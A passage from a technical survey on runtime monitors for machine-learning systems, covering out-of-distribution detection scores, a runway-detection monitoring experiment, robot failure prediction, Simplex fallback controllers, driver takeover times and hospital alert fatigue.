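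Each property detects only some faults. On their last flight, Torens and colleagues stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to simulate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed. But the edge amount was at most 0.01 with the tape on and at least 0.1 on the comparison flights, so a threshold between those values would have separated the two groups completely. Because a single measure can miss faults, the review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring several sources at once, including sensor data, the flow of data through the system and the model's response time.

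None of the four properties describes what is in the picture, so a photograph of a motorway would pass if it had the same brightness, colour, contrast and edges as a photograph of a runway. More checks also mean more false alarms. If each property flagged 2% of familiar images, the monitor would reject between 2% and 8% of them, depending on how much the flagged groups overlapped.

### Softmax and energy scores

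The simplest OMS monitor uses the model's own confidence. A classifier first computes a number for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A monitor can reject a classifier's answer when the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class, falls below a threshold. This takes almost no extra computation and needs only the model's output, plus some labelled cases to choose the threshold.

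Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) showed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability a classifier assigns to its top answer, separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well. The AUROC was 0.97 for a classifier of handwritten digits, 0.93 for CIFAR-10 and 0.87 for a harder set with 100 classes.

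The probabilities are much less reliable as literal estimates of how likely an answer is to be correct. The digit classifier's wrong answers had an average MSP of 86%, and random noise produced an average MSP of 91%. MSP could still separate noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits usually scored even higher. An engineer therefore has to find the threshold by experiment and cannot assume that a prediction with an MSP of 90% is safe to trust.

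One cause of the problem is that softmax uses only the differences between logits. Take a model with two classes. Logits of 10 and 5 give an MSP of 0.993, and so do logits of 5 and 0, although the first pair might come from a clear photograph and the second from something the model barely responds to. The energy score keeps the information that softmax discards:

E(x) = −T · ln Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is a scaling constant, normally 1. The first pair of logits has an energy of about −10.0 and the second about −5.0. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy because training lowers it for them, so the monitor rejects inputs whose energy is too high.

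In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), a CIFAR-10 classifier had a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 1.0 on one of its own test images and 0.99 on a picture of a house number, which belonged to none of its classes. The energies of the two images were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar ones, MSP wrongly accepted 51% of the unfamiliar images on average and energy wrongly accepted 33%. However, energy had a lower AUROC than MSP on images of textures and house numbers. Both scores fail when an unfamiliar input produces a large logit for one class, as striped patterns may do for a classifier that has learned to recognise zebras by their stripes.

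### Distances and boxes in the hidden layers

Other OMS monitors examine a hidden layer of the network. The layer turns each input into a list of numbers, called its features, which tend to be similar for inputs of the same class. An input is suspicious if its features are far from those of every known class.

The Mahalanobis distance, which *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applied to neural networks, allows for how much each feature normally varies. Let h(x) be the features of input x, μ_c the average features of class c in the training data, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary and move together. The squared distance to the nearest class is

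D(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

and the monitor rejects inputs for which D is large. If there is one feature with a standard deviation of 2, a value 6 away from the class average has a squared distance of 9. With a standard deviation of 6, it would be only 1. The method needs labelled training data and access to the hidden layer.

It also assumes that the features of each class form a cloud with the same, roughly Gaussian shape. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) shows that some networks violate this assumption, partly because the overall magnitude of their features varies so much. In one test, two vision models with similar accuracy let through 58.2% and 31.3% of the unfamiliar images. The paper proposes normalising the features so that only their direction counts.

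Normalising cannot help when the model never learned the relevant difference. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A network trained without dogs is unlikely to learn what distinguishes them from cats, and the features of the two overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

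Box abstraction replaces the distance with a yes-or-no test. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, build the monitor as follows:

1. Run the training data through the network and record the hidden-layer values of every input it classifies correctly.
2. Within each class, group similar inputs into clusters.
3. For each cluster, store the lowest and highest value of every neuron. These limits form a box.
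4. When a new input arrives, note the predicted class and accept the prediction only if the input's values fall inside one of that class's boxes.

In one worked example, a class produced values from 0 to 0.04 in the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 in the second. A new input with that predicted class and the values (0.02, 0.35) would pass, while one with (0.20, 0.35) would fail because 0.20 is outside the first neuron's range. The test is fast because it takes only two comparisons per neuron.

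A box can include space that no training input occupied. The values (0.04, 0.39) lie in the corner of the example box and would pass, although no training input came near them. Clustering produces smaller boxes, which reduces the empty space but does not eliminate it. Guérin and colleagues tested a simple version with one box per class in their 54 scenarios. It caught 77% of the model's errors on average, and 68% of its rejections were justified. When they also used misclassified training images to build the boxes, the share of errors caught fell to 75%, because these outliers widened the boxes.

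The original method also treats a value just outside the box like one far outside. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, count how many values exceed their limits and take the lowest count among the boxes for the predicted class:

score(x) = min over boxes of (number of values outside the box's limits)

An engineer can then choose how many violations to tolerate. This version also covers several layers at once. It separated familiar from unfamiliar images well on standard benchmarks, but those benchmarks do not measure how many errors it would catch.

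*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a check that is easier to interpret. Researchers first identify the internal features that the landing model relies on, and the monitor then rejects any prediction made without them. This could catch a confident answer based on the wrong part of the image. The paper also uses the term "out-of-model-scope", but applies it to any input that lacks these features, even if the model's answer is correct.

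Hidden-layer scores are less useful for diagnosis than edge amount, which at least suggests blur when it is low. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared several detectors on classifiers for CIFAR-10. The detectors separated familiar from unfamiliar images well, but their scores for different kinds of unfamiliar image overlapped heavily, so a high score reveals little about what is wrong.

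### Ensembles, conformal sets and video frames

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task. If they disagree about an input, at least some of them must be wrong. Li and colleagues give the standard way to measure this, where H is entropy (here, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread across the answers):

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

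Suppose one model gives probabilities of 90% and 10% to two answers and another gives 10% and 90%. The average prediction is 50–50, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each model's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The disagreement is the difference, 0.53 bits. If both models had given 50–50, the disagreement would be zero, because both predictions would mark the case as equally ambiguous.

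An ensemble of five models needs about five times the computing power, which is a serious drawback on an aircraft or in a car. The ensemble fails when every model makes the same mistake, as models with the same training data often do. Li and colleagues point out that disagreement between the models shrinks as the training set grows, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist.

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to add a margin to each new answer. In runway detection, engineers take n labelled images that were not used in training and measure how far each predicted box would have to grow to contain the whole runway. To cover the runway in at least 90% of new images, they sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position 0.9 · (n + 1), rounded up. With 999 images, that is the 900th smallest. If that error is 12 pixels, they extend every future box by 12 pixels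 on each side. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to two YOLO runway detectors, which find objects in a single pass over the image.

For a classifier, the same procedure yields a set of labels instead of a margin, and a monitor can reject any input whose set contains more than one. The 90% guarantee requires new images to come from the same conditions as the 999. It is also an average, so coverage could be 99% in clear air and 60% in haze. And a margin is no use if the model finds no runway at all. (A related calculation produces p-values, which help to detect changes across many cases.)

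Consistency checks compare a detector's outputs across successive video frames. An airliner approaching at 70 m/s travels less than 5 m between frames at 15 frames per second, so the runway should grow smoothly in the image without jumping or vanishing. A monitor can measure how much the detector's boxes around the runway overlap from one frame to the next, and raise an alarm if the overlap is too low. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Other rules can flag a box of impossible size or an object that keeps changing its label. These checks need no access to the network, but experts have to write them for each task, and a detector that steadily followed the wrong strip of tarmac would pass them all.

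### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues used LARD, a public dataset of landing images. Its training set has 12,212 synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio, and the team kept only the 7,868 that lay inside the landing cone. They trained a small detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 of these, showing 22 runways, and used the other 1,458, showing five different runways, for validation. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, with one runway per image.

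A detection counted as correct only if its IoU with the real runway was at least 0.7, which is stricter than the usual 0.5. The whole image counted as an error if the model missed the runway or drew a false box. The detector discarded any box with a confidence below 0.695, so it had a simple confidence check before the team added any monitors.

The team tested the landing-cone rules as the ODD monitor, the four image properties as the OOD monitor and box abstraction as the OMS monitor. It used three measures, each a share of all n test images:

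- Safety gain = (wrong outputs that the monitor rejects) / n
- Residual hazard = (wrong outputs that the monitor accepts) / n
- Availability cost = (correct outputs that the monitor rejects) / n

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate. The table gives the results per 1,000 images, and the last column follows from the others:

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
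|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
| OMS | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
| ODD + OOD | 74 | 127 | 275 | 19.5% |
| ODD + OMS | 74 | 127 | 203 | 17.6% |
| OOD + OMS | 71 | 131 | 202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

The model was wrong on 202 of every 1,000 images, although the published figures are slightly inconsistent, since the reported recall of 0.781 implies at least 219 errors. Together, the three monitors caught 97 of the 202 errors, missed 105 and rejected 311 correct outputs. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, which is true in that each caught errors the others missed.

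But the monitors achieved much of this by rejecting many images, 408 of every 1,000. Rejecting 408 at random would have caught about 82 errors, only 15 fewer than the monitors caught. The images that passed all three monitors still had an error rate of 17.7%, compared with 20.2% without monitors. Only the OMS monitor clearly picked out errors. Of the images it rejected, 38% were errors, compared with about 22% for each of the other two.

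The ODD monitor is still useful because it enforces the agreed operating conditions, and the flight tests by Torens and colleagues show that leaving those conditions can do serious damage. But in the runway test, the model was right on 78% of the images outside the landing cone and about 80% of those inside it, so whether an image was inside the cone had little bearing on whether the model failed. The strict IoU threshold may also have made the monitors look worse, since a slightly misplaced box counts as an error but may not show up in the hidden layers. Dario and colleagues also deliberately chose simple monitors to illustrate the three kinds.

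They consider the availability too low for use in safety-critical systems. The monitors rejected 39% of the model's correct outputs, and every rejection leaves the aircraft dependent on its fallback. The effect would depend on when the rejections came. If they were scattered, the next usable frame might arrive within a tenth of a second, but if they all came on one approach to an unusually bright runway, the system might be unavailable for the whole landing. The experiment treated each image separately, so its results don't show whether rejections would be scattered or clustered.

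### The corrupted images

In a second test, the team altered the same 2,212 images with brightness changes, fog, two kinds of blur and random noise, each at three levels of severity. The aircraft's position stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not have noticed anything, and only the other two took part. These are some of the results per 1,000 images:

| Corruption (level) | Model errors | Caught by OOD | Correct outputs rejected by OOD | Caught by OMS | Correct outputs rejected by OMS |
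|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog (2) | 261 | 199 | 587 | 57 | 86 |
| Frosted blur (2) | 386 | 60 | 134 | 62 | 108 |
| Defocus blur (2) | 421 | 421 | 579 | 94 | 116 |
| Gaussian noise (1) | 319 | 319 | 679 | 39 | 114 |
| Gaussian noise (2) | 600 | 600 | 400 | 37 | 146 |
| Gaussian noise (3) | 816 | 816 | 184 | 47 | 85 |

The OOD monitor missed no errors in six of the 15 settings, including all three levels of noise, but it did so by rejecting almost every image. It rejected all of them in five of those settings and accepted two in 1,000 in the sixth, which had the mildest noise. Rejecting everything is reasonable at the highest noise level, where the model was wrong four times out of five. At the lowest level, though, the monitor rejected 679 of the 681 images the model got right. Dario and colleagues regard this as acceptable because such corruption is rare, which is true of a faulty sensor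 but less clearly true of fog.

The OOD monitor did badly on frosted blur. At the middle level, it rejected 194 images and caught only 60 of 386 errors, while rejecting 194 images at random would have caught about 75.

The OMS monitor missed most errors in every one of the 15 settings. It did best at the highest brightness, where it caught about a third. At the middle noise level, it rejected 6% of the wrong outputs and 37% of the correct ones, which is much worse than chance. The monitor checks the internal values behind each runway the model detects, so one likely reason is that it has nothing to check when noise makes the model miss the runway entirely. Dario and colleagues do not report missed runways separately from misplaced boxes, so their results cannot confirm this.

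They recommend running the OOD monitor first to remove badly degraded images and leaving finer judgements to the OMS monitor. The results on corrupted images support that order. On the ordinary test images, however, adding the OOD monitor to the other two caught 23 more errors per 1,000 but also rejected 108 more correct outputs, and the error rate among accepted images did not improve.

### Evidence from newer vision and language models

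Simple confidence scores have worked well for finding errors on familiar inputs. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) compared many scores on older convolutional networks and on vision transformers, a newer design. Scores based on the output probabilities were best at detecting misclassified images in both. Other scores did better on unfamiliar images, and the best choice depended on the type of network and how far the images differed from the training data. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) reports that methods tuned to detect out-of-distribution inputs are generally worse at detecting errors. Its method builds failure detection into the model's training.

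Unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect. Li and colleagues tested 14 vision models trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, MSP, energy and similar scores let through more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Many ordinary photographs also received suspicious scores because they showed several objects and so had more than one reasonable label.

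Larger models reduced the problem but did not remove it. Li and colleagues gave a simple classifier the features from the largest model they tested, along with labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real monitor would not have such examples. Even so, the classifier's AUROC on the hardest set was more than 5 percentage points below a perfect score, and the real detection methods did worse.

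Li and colleagues conclude that detecting unfamiliar inputs with a classifier trained only on familiar ones is fundamentally misguided. Their argument is strongest for images of new classes, where any answer the model gives is wrong, and weaker where the model could still be right. For example, they tested BART, a language model from 2019 that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its confidence scores missed more than 95% of the examples from a second dataset, SNLI. But SNLI poses the same kind of question, so BART may have answered many of them correctly, and a monitor that rejected them all would have been unhelpful. The scores also missed more than 92% of the examples from a dataset with a different task, which is a more serious failure.

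*OODBench* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, and all did significantly worse on its hard OOD cases than on familiar ones. Two older models that match pictures with descriptions, CLIP and BLIP2, were often highly confident that an object was absent when it was present, so a confidence threshold would have missed those errors. BART, CLIP and BLIP2 are all several generations old, and these results do not show how well confidence scores would predict errors in the largest models of late 2026.

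A score meant to detect unfamiliar inputs can even rank them backwards when engineers apply it to a different kind of model. *CURE-OOD* (2026) examined models that use medical scans to predict how long patients will survive. Scores designed for classifiers treat large logits as a sign of a familiar input. In a survival model, the logits represent the risk of an event such as death, and scans taken with unfamiliar settings tended to receive higher risks. The scores could therefore flag familiar scans and pass unfamiliar ones. A hospital could discover this reversal before launch by testing the monitor on a few hundred of its own scans, including some taken with different settings.

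## Catching a failure as it unfolds and handing over control

The runway monitors judged each image separately. But a landing, a drive or a robot's task involves many decisions in a row, and it can go wrong even if each one looks normal. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot arm that gripped a block too loosely and dropped it where it was hard to reach. The arm then kept trying until its time ran out. A monitor that checked single images might have found nothing wrong, since a block on a table is a familiar sight and reaching for it is a sensible action.

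A monitor has to check several steps together to detect this kind of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor with two checks that do this. One compares the robot's successive plans, because conflicting plans can lead to a collision. The other uses a vision-language model (an AI model that handles images and text) to assess from video whether the task is progressing, because a robot can follow a consistent plan without making progress.

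### The time budget

An alarm is useful only if there is still time to act on it. Counting from the moment a fault appears, the condition is

detection delay + decision time + fallback time < time to harm

The detection delay ends when the monitor raises an alarm, and the decision time ends when the fallback starts. The fallback time is how long the fallback then takes to prevent the harm.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and its camera system fails to detect a stationary lorry 70 m ahead. At that speed, the car will hit the lorry in 3.5 seconds. The fallback is to brake at 4 m/s², the lowest demand that counts as emergency braking in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012). The stopping distance is

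v² / 2a = 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 m

This leaves 20 m, which the car covers in one second, so detection and decision together must take less than a second. (Braking to a stop takes 5 seconds but uses only 2.5 seconds of the budget, because the car would cover the same 50 m in 2.5 seconds at its original speed.) The car stops 10 m short of the lorry if detection and decision take 0.5 seconds, but hits it at about 32 km/h if they take 1.5 seconds.

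The time budget also limits how long engineers can wait for more evidence to reduce false alarms. At ten frames per second, a rule that requires five bad frames in a row takes about half a second, which is half the time the car has to spare.

### ReAP: recognising a failure and predicting one

One way to gain time is to judge an action before the robot carries it out. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, built a monitor called ReAP that does this alongside an ordinary visual check. It has two branches:

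- The detector looks at the current camera images and estimates the risk that the task is failing.
- The predictor takes the same images and the robot's next few planned movements, predicts how the detector's internal summary of the scene will change, and estimates the risk in that predicted state.

ReAP raises an alarm if either branch, the predictor or the detector, exceeds its threshold. The predictor can warn of a bad movement while the scene still looks normal, and the detector can flag a visible failure, such as an object that has tipped over.

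Liu and colleagues trained the monitor on recordings of successful and failed runs, without needing anyone to mark when a failure began. In a successful run, the target risk was 0 throughout, and in a failed run it rose steadily from 0 at the first frame to 1 at the last. They then set the thresholds using other successful runs. The thresholds change during a task because the normal level of risk differs between, say, moving an arm through the air and gripping a plate.

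The researchers tested ReAP on a real robot with two arms and three cameras. The robot ran π0.5, a policy (a model that turns images and instructions into movements) that they had fine-tuned separately for each of three tasks. The robot folded a garment several times in Fold Cloth, stacked three dishes in Stack Plates, and put four cubes into a container in Pick Cubes. Each task had 40 test runs.

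| Task | Robot's success rate | ReAP's balanced accuracy | ReAP's time-weighted score | Best rival's time-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold Cloth | 60% | 0.713 | 0.603 | 0.624 |
| Stack Plates | 75% | 0.900 | 0.818 | 0.801 |
| Pick Cubes | 50% | 0.800 | 0.718 | 0.668 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the failed runs in which the monitor raised an alarm and the successful runs in which it did not. It ignores when the alarm came. Liu and colleagues therefore used balanced time-weighted accuracy (bTWA) as their main measure:

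bTWA = ½ · [ (1 / N_fail) · Σ (1 − t_i / T_i) + N_TN / N_succ ]

The sum covers the failed runs that the monitor caught. For each run, t_i is the time of the first alarm and T_i is the length of the run. N_fail and N_succ are the numbers of failed and successful runs, and N_TN is the number of successful runs without an alarm. A failure caught a quarter of the way through counts as 0.75, and a missed one counts as 0.

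A monitor that never raised an alarm, or raised one at the start of every run, would score 0.5. ReAP's 0.603 on Fold Cloth is therefore only a modest improvement, and another monitor, SAFE-MLP, scored higher. ReAP's lead on Stack Plates is also uncertain. At a 75% success rate, 40 runs include about ten failures, so catching one more failure early could raise a monitor's score by up to 0.05, about three times ReAP's lead.

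ReAP is fast enough for many robots. On a data-centre graphics processor, the policy took 67 ms to plan its next movements. The detector took 9.7 ms and could run before the policy finished. The predictor added 14 ms to the policy's time, for a total of 81 ms. STAC, which samples many alternative actions and compares them, took 224 ms, and Diff-DAgger, the slowest alternative, took 776 ms. In the braking example, a 776 ms check would use more than three quarters of the one second available.

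In simulations with another policy, OpenVLA, ReAP's either-branch rule caught 62 of 75 failures at one threshold setting but also raised false alarms in 21 of 75 successful runs. Requiring both branches to agree would have caught only 41 failures, with six false alarms. The monitor also adapted poorly to simulated tasks that were absent from its training data. Its time-weighted score on them was 0.568, slightly better than the other methods but not far above 0.5.

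In another simulated test, a vision-language model estimated when each failure had begun. Excluding missed failures, ReAP's alarms came before that point by an average of 8% of a run's length with OpenVLA and 4.5% with a policy called π0. During the real-robot tests, the researchers only recorded the alarms and let the robot continue, so the tests did not establish whether stopping or correcting it would have saved any tasks.

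### When acting on an alarm makes things worse

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested the effect of acting on alarms, though with other monitors and only in simulation. They saved the complete state of the robot and its policy at regular intervals during 1,562 runs, then tried different responses from those saved states, producing 128,340 alternative continuations. They counted a moment as recoverable if, by a cautious estimate, the robot had at least a 50% chance of finishing the task in the remaining time.

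A strong version of OpenVLA failed in 66 runs, and only 14 of these had any moment from which the robot could have recovered by continuing. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm froze, released any object it was holding, backed away and started again, raised that number to 34. The last such moment typically came at step 64 of 220. One monitor, which raised an alarm when the gripper had stopped moving for too long, caught 88% of the failures, but on average only at step 133.

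The same recovery script was less effective than letting the robot continue when the researchers tested it with a deliberately weakened policy. Of 51 failures, 50 had a moment from which the robot could have recovered by continuing, but only 43 had one from which it could have recovered using the script. A fallback therefore needs its own tests with the system it is meant to rescue.

Stopping and starting again was rarely worthwhile either. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set the cost of one reset at 1 and the cost of a typical successful run at 0.1. They then worked out the highest false-alarm rate at which stopping pays off. In words, it is

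(failures per success × share of failures caught × running cost saved per caught failure) / cost of a false alarm

There were 0.159 failures per success, and the gripper monitor caught a share of 0.879 of them. Catching a failure saved 87 steps, equivalent to about 0.09 resets. A false alarm added the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, because the robot had to abandon a good run and begin another. Acting on the alarms would therefore break even at a false-alarm rate of 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.09 / 1.24, or about 1% of successful runs. The monitor's actual rate was 7.25%, so acting on its alarms increased the work per completed task, measured in resets, by about 28%. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would break even only at a false-alarm rate of 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs, depending on the policy and on when the false alarms came.

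With the two strong policies, no monitor was shown to do better than never intervening. Yet the usual measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons. One reason is that every failure in the data lasted the full 220 steps, so a score that only counted steps separated failures from successes perfectly.

These results apply to failures that only waste time. If catching each failure had also prevented damage equivalent to one reset, the gripper monitor's break-even rate would rise from 1% to about 11%, and acting on its alarms would be worthwhile. When a failure can injure someone, a much higher false-alarm rate may be acceptable, provided the alarm comes in time and the fallback is safe.

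### Switching to a simpler controller

In the Simplex architecture, a form of run-time assurance, a complex controller operates only while a simpler, verified one is able to take over. Engineers first proposed it as a way to test new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). *GURU* (2026) traces it to work by Sha in 2001 and reports later uses in aircraft flight control and spacecraft. It works as follows:

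1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network, proposes an action.
2. A decision module checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe after that action.
3. If it could, the system carries out the action.
4. If it could not, the simple controller takes over.
5. The decision module returns control to the complex controller once the system is safe and stable again.

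The complex controller does not need to be verified, which is useful because nobody can fully verify most large neural networks. But the simple controller must be able to recover from the state the system is in at the handover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that a safe switching rule depends on how well engineers know which states the simple controller can recover from.

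In the braking example, the simple controller only brakes, and it needs 50 m to stop. If the decision module checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, during which the car travels 2 m, it must switch to this controller while the lorry is at least 52 m away. If it waits until 45 m, the verified controller will brake as designed but still hit the lorry at about 23 km/h. On a wet road that allows a deceleration of only 3 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 67 m, so a rule based on dry roads would switch too late.

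The simple controller also needs information that does not depend on the failed part. If it uses the same camera system that missed the lorry, it will get no signal to brake. As with ensembles, identical copies of a component can share the same faults, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or sensors. One option would be a radar that measures the distance to the lorry.

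Switching too readily can also cause harm. A car that brakes hard for a plastic bag may be hit from behind, even if the proof that its braking controller is correct has no errors, because the proof covers only the dangers that the engineers included in it.

### Stopping safely

A safe stop is the simplest fallback for many robots and road vehicles. It is safer than carrying on if the system can still steer and brake well enough to reach a stopping place, and if standing still there is less dangerous than moving. A warehouse robot with an empty gripper usually meets both conditions, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway may not meet either.

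UN Regulation 157 (in the copy on MarkLines, an automotive information site) requires cars that keep their lane automatically to be able to stop if the driver does not respond to a request to take over. New UN rules for automated driving also include a safe stop, which puts the car in a "mitigated risk condition", according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle security software.

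That term says little about where the vehicle ends up. The engineering body SAE raised this problem in a comment on the draft, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The draft did not define an unsafe stopping place, and manufacturers did not have to report a vehicle that reached the required condition in one. A car stranded on a railway crossing could then count as a successful fallback. (Robotaxi incidents, which belong with incident reports, give real examples of vehicles stopping in bad places.)

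A landing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so if its runway detector fails, the fallback has to keep it flying, for example by switching to radio guidance, letting the pilots land by sight, or abandoning the approach and climbing away. Radio guidance requires working equipment on the ground, landing by sight requires a visible runway, and climbing away requires enough height, engine power and fuel. Climbing away is much safer than continuing towards a runway that nobody can locate, but it leads to a second approach, on which the detector may fail again. A monitor that often rejects correct outputs, as the runway monitors did, could therefore add risk.

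### Handing over to a person

Handing control to a person is only safer than letting the system continue if someone is available, understands the situation and has enough time to act. The system also has to remain safe until that person is in control. For example, if a monitor has just rejected the output of a car's driving model, another system must steer for the next few seconds.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on drivers who take over from an automated car. It defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. An earlier analysis of 520 cases found a mean of 2.72 seconds, but study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The distribution has a long tail of slow drivers, so a time limit based on the mean would be too short for many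 people.

In the braking example, a driver who takes 2.7 seconds to respond begins to brake after 54 m and hits the lorry at about 59 km/h. Even if the car braked twice as hard, at 8 m/s², detection and takeover together would have to take less than 2.25 seconds to avoid a collision. A car in this position needs automatic braking, because an average driver would respond too late.

The first movement of the wheel or pedal is also only the start of safe control. Liang and colleagues divide the budget for a handover into two parts:

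time budget = takeover time + buffer

In one comparison of studies, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to take over from the automated system. The recommended warning times ranged from 5 to 15 seconds and left drivers a further 6 seconds. Many experiments have used 7 seconds, but some researchers found that drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation after that time. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds' warning but most safely with 7, so a quick reaction does not show that the driver is ready.

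To give the driver more time, the car must recognise trouble further ahead. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), ten seconds' warning means noticing the problem from 300 m away. Some cars on the road give much less warning. In real-vehicle tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars asked the driver to take over only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before they left their lane, which was far too late for an average driver.

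A takeover request can come too early. Liang and colleagues report that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and not respond, because nothing seems wrong yet. They propose that cars predict each driver's takeover time, for instance from where the driver is looking and whether their hands are free, and adjust the time budget to match. This is sensible in principle, but how the size of the buffer affects the safety of the handover still needs testing.

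UN Regulation 157 requires a car to switch off films and other distractions on its built-in displays when it asks the driver to take over. According to AUTOCRYPT, the newer UN rules require a car that relies on a human fallback to check that the person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe state, so even a car designed around human takeover needs a second fallback that works without a person.

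### Alerts that people ignore

Hospital staff receive far more alarms than drivers do. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic sepsis model's alerts in 2023. The health system was apparently Yale's, where the model raised more than 140,000 alerts in ten months, or about 460 a day, according to AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap*. AgileMD sells a rival product, and a nurse may read an alert without acknowledging it. Even so, the 13% figure suggests that most of the alerts had little effect.

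Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts after receiving too many, especially if most are false or useless. It also occurs with much simpler technology. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. The effects were mainly negative in 30 of them, and staff sometimes ignored the alarms or turned them off.

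Ignoring an alert can be the right decision. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about supposedly very severe drug interactions. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Nearly half of the alerts concerned a single combination of blood thinners. The override rate is therefore a better measure of the alerts than of the doctors' attention. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends that hospitals also record why staff override an alert, how quickly they respond and what happens to the patient.

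### Fewer, graded and better-timed alerts

The obvious remedy is to send fewer alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre whose staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with narrower criteria. This cut alerts by 75%, and staff accepted the new version more readily. Some unnecessary alerts come from simple design errors. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that interrupted doctors if they opened a patient's medication list before the pharmacist had finished checking it.

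Muting alerts by a blanket rule can make a monitor nearly useless. Many hospitals let staff mute a sepsis alert for some time after it appears. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* simulated this by silencing the second version of Epic's sepsis model for eight hours after each alert. The AUROC, with each prediction counted separately, fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. The timing of the alerts probably explains much of the drop. The model raised alerts most often in the first two hours of a stay, and 72% of sepsis cases began within the first 12 hours, so an early false alarm could silence the model while a patient was becoming septic.

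In the same study, when the model gave an alert before sepsis began, the median warning was two hours, and for a quarter of these patients it was 45 minutes or less. That time could easily pass while a nurse waits for a second alert or a doctor is busy elsewhere.

Grading alerts by severity helps staff notice the important ones. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* cites an analysis of drug-interaction warnings from 2004. Doctors accepted all of the most severe warnings at the hospital where the software graded them, but only 34% at the hospital where it did not. Other differences between the two hospitals may explain part of the gap.

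Hospitals can also reserve more insistent alerts, such as phone calls, for urgent cases. In *Development and implementation of "Check of Medication Appropriateness" (CMA)*, doctors followed 56% of pharmacists' recommendations when they were sent as an electronic note and 83% when the pharmacist also phoned. Phone calls take pharmacists' time and interrupt doctors, so they work only if the hospital uses them sparingly.

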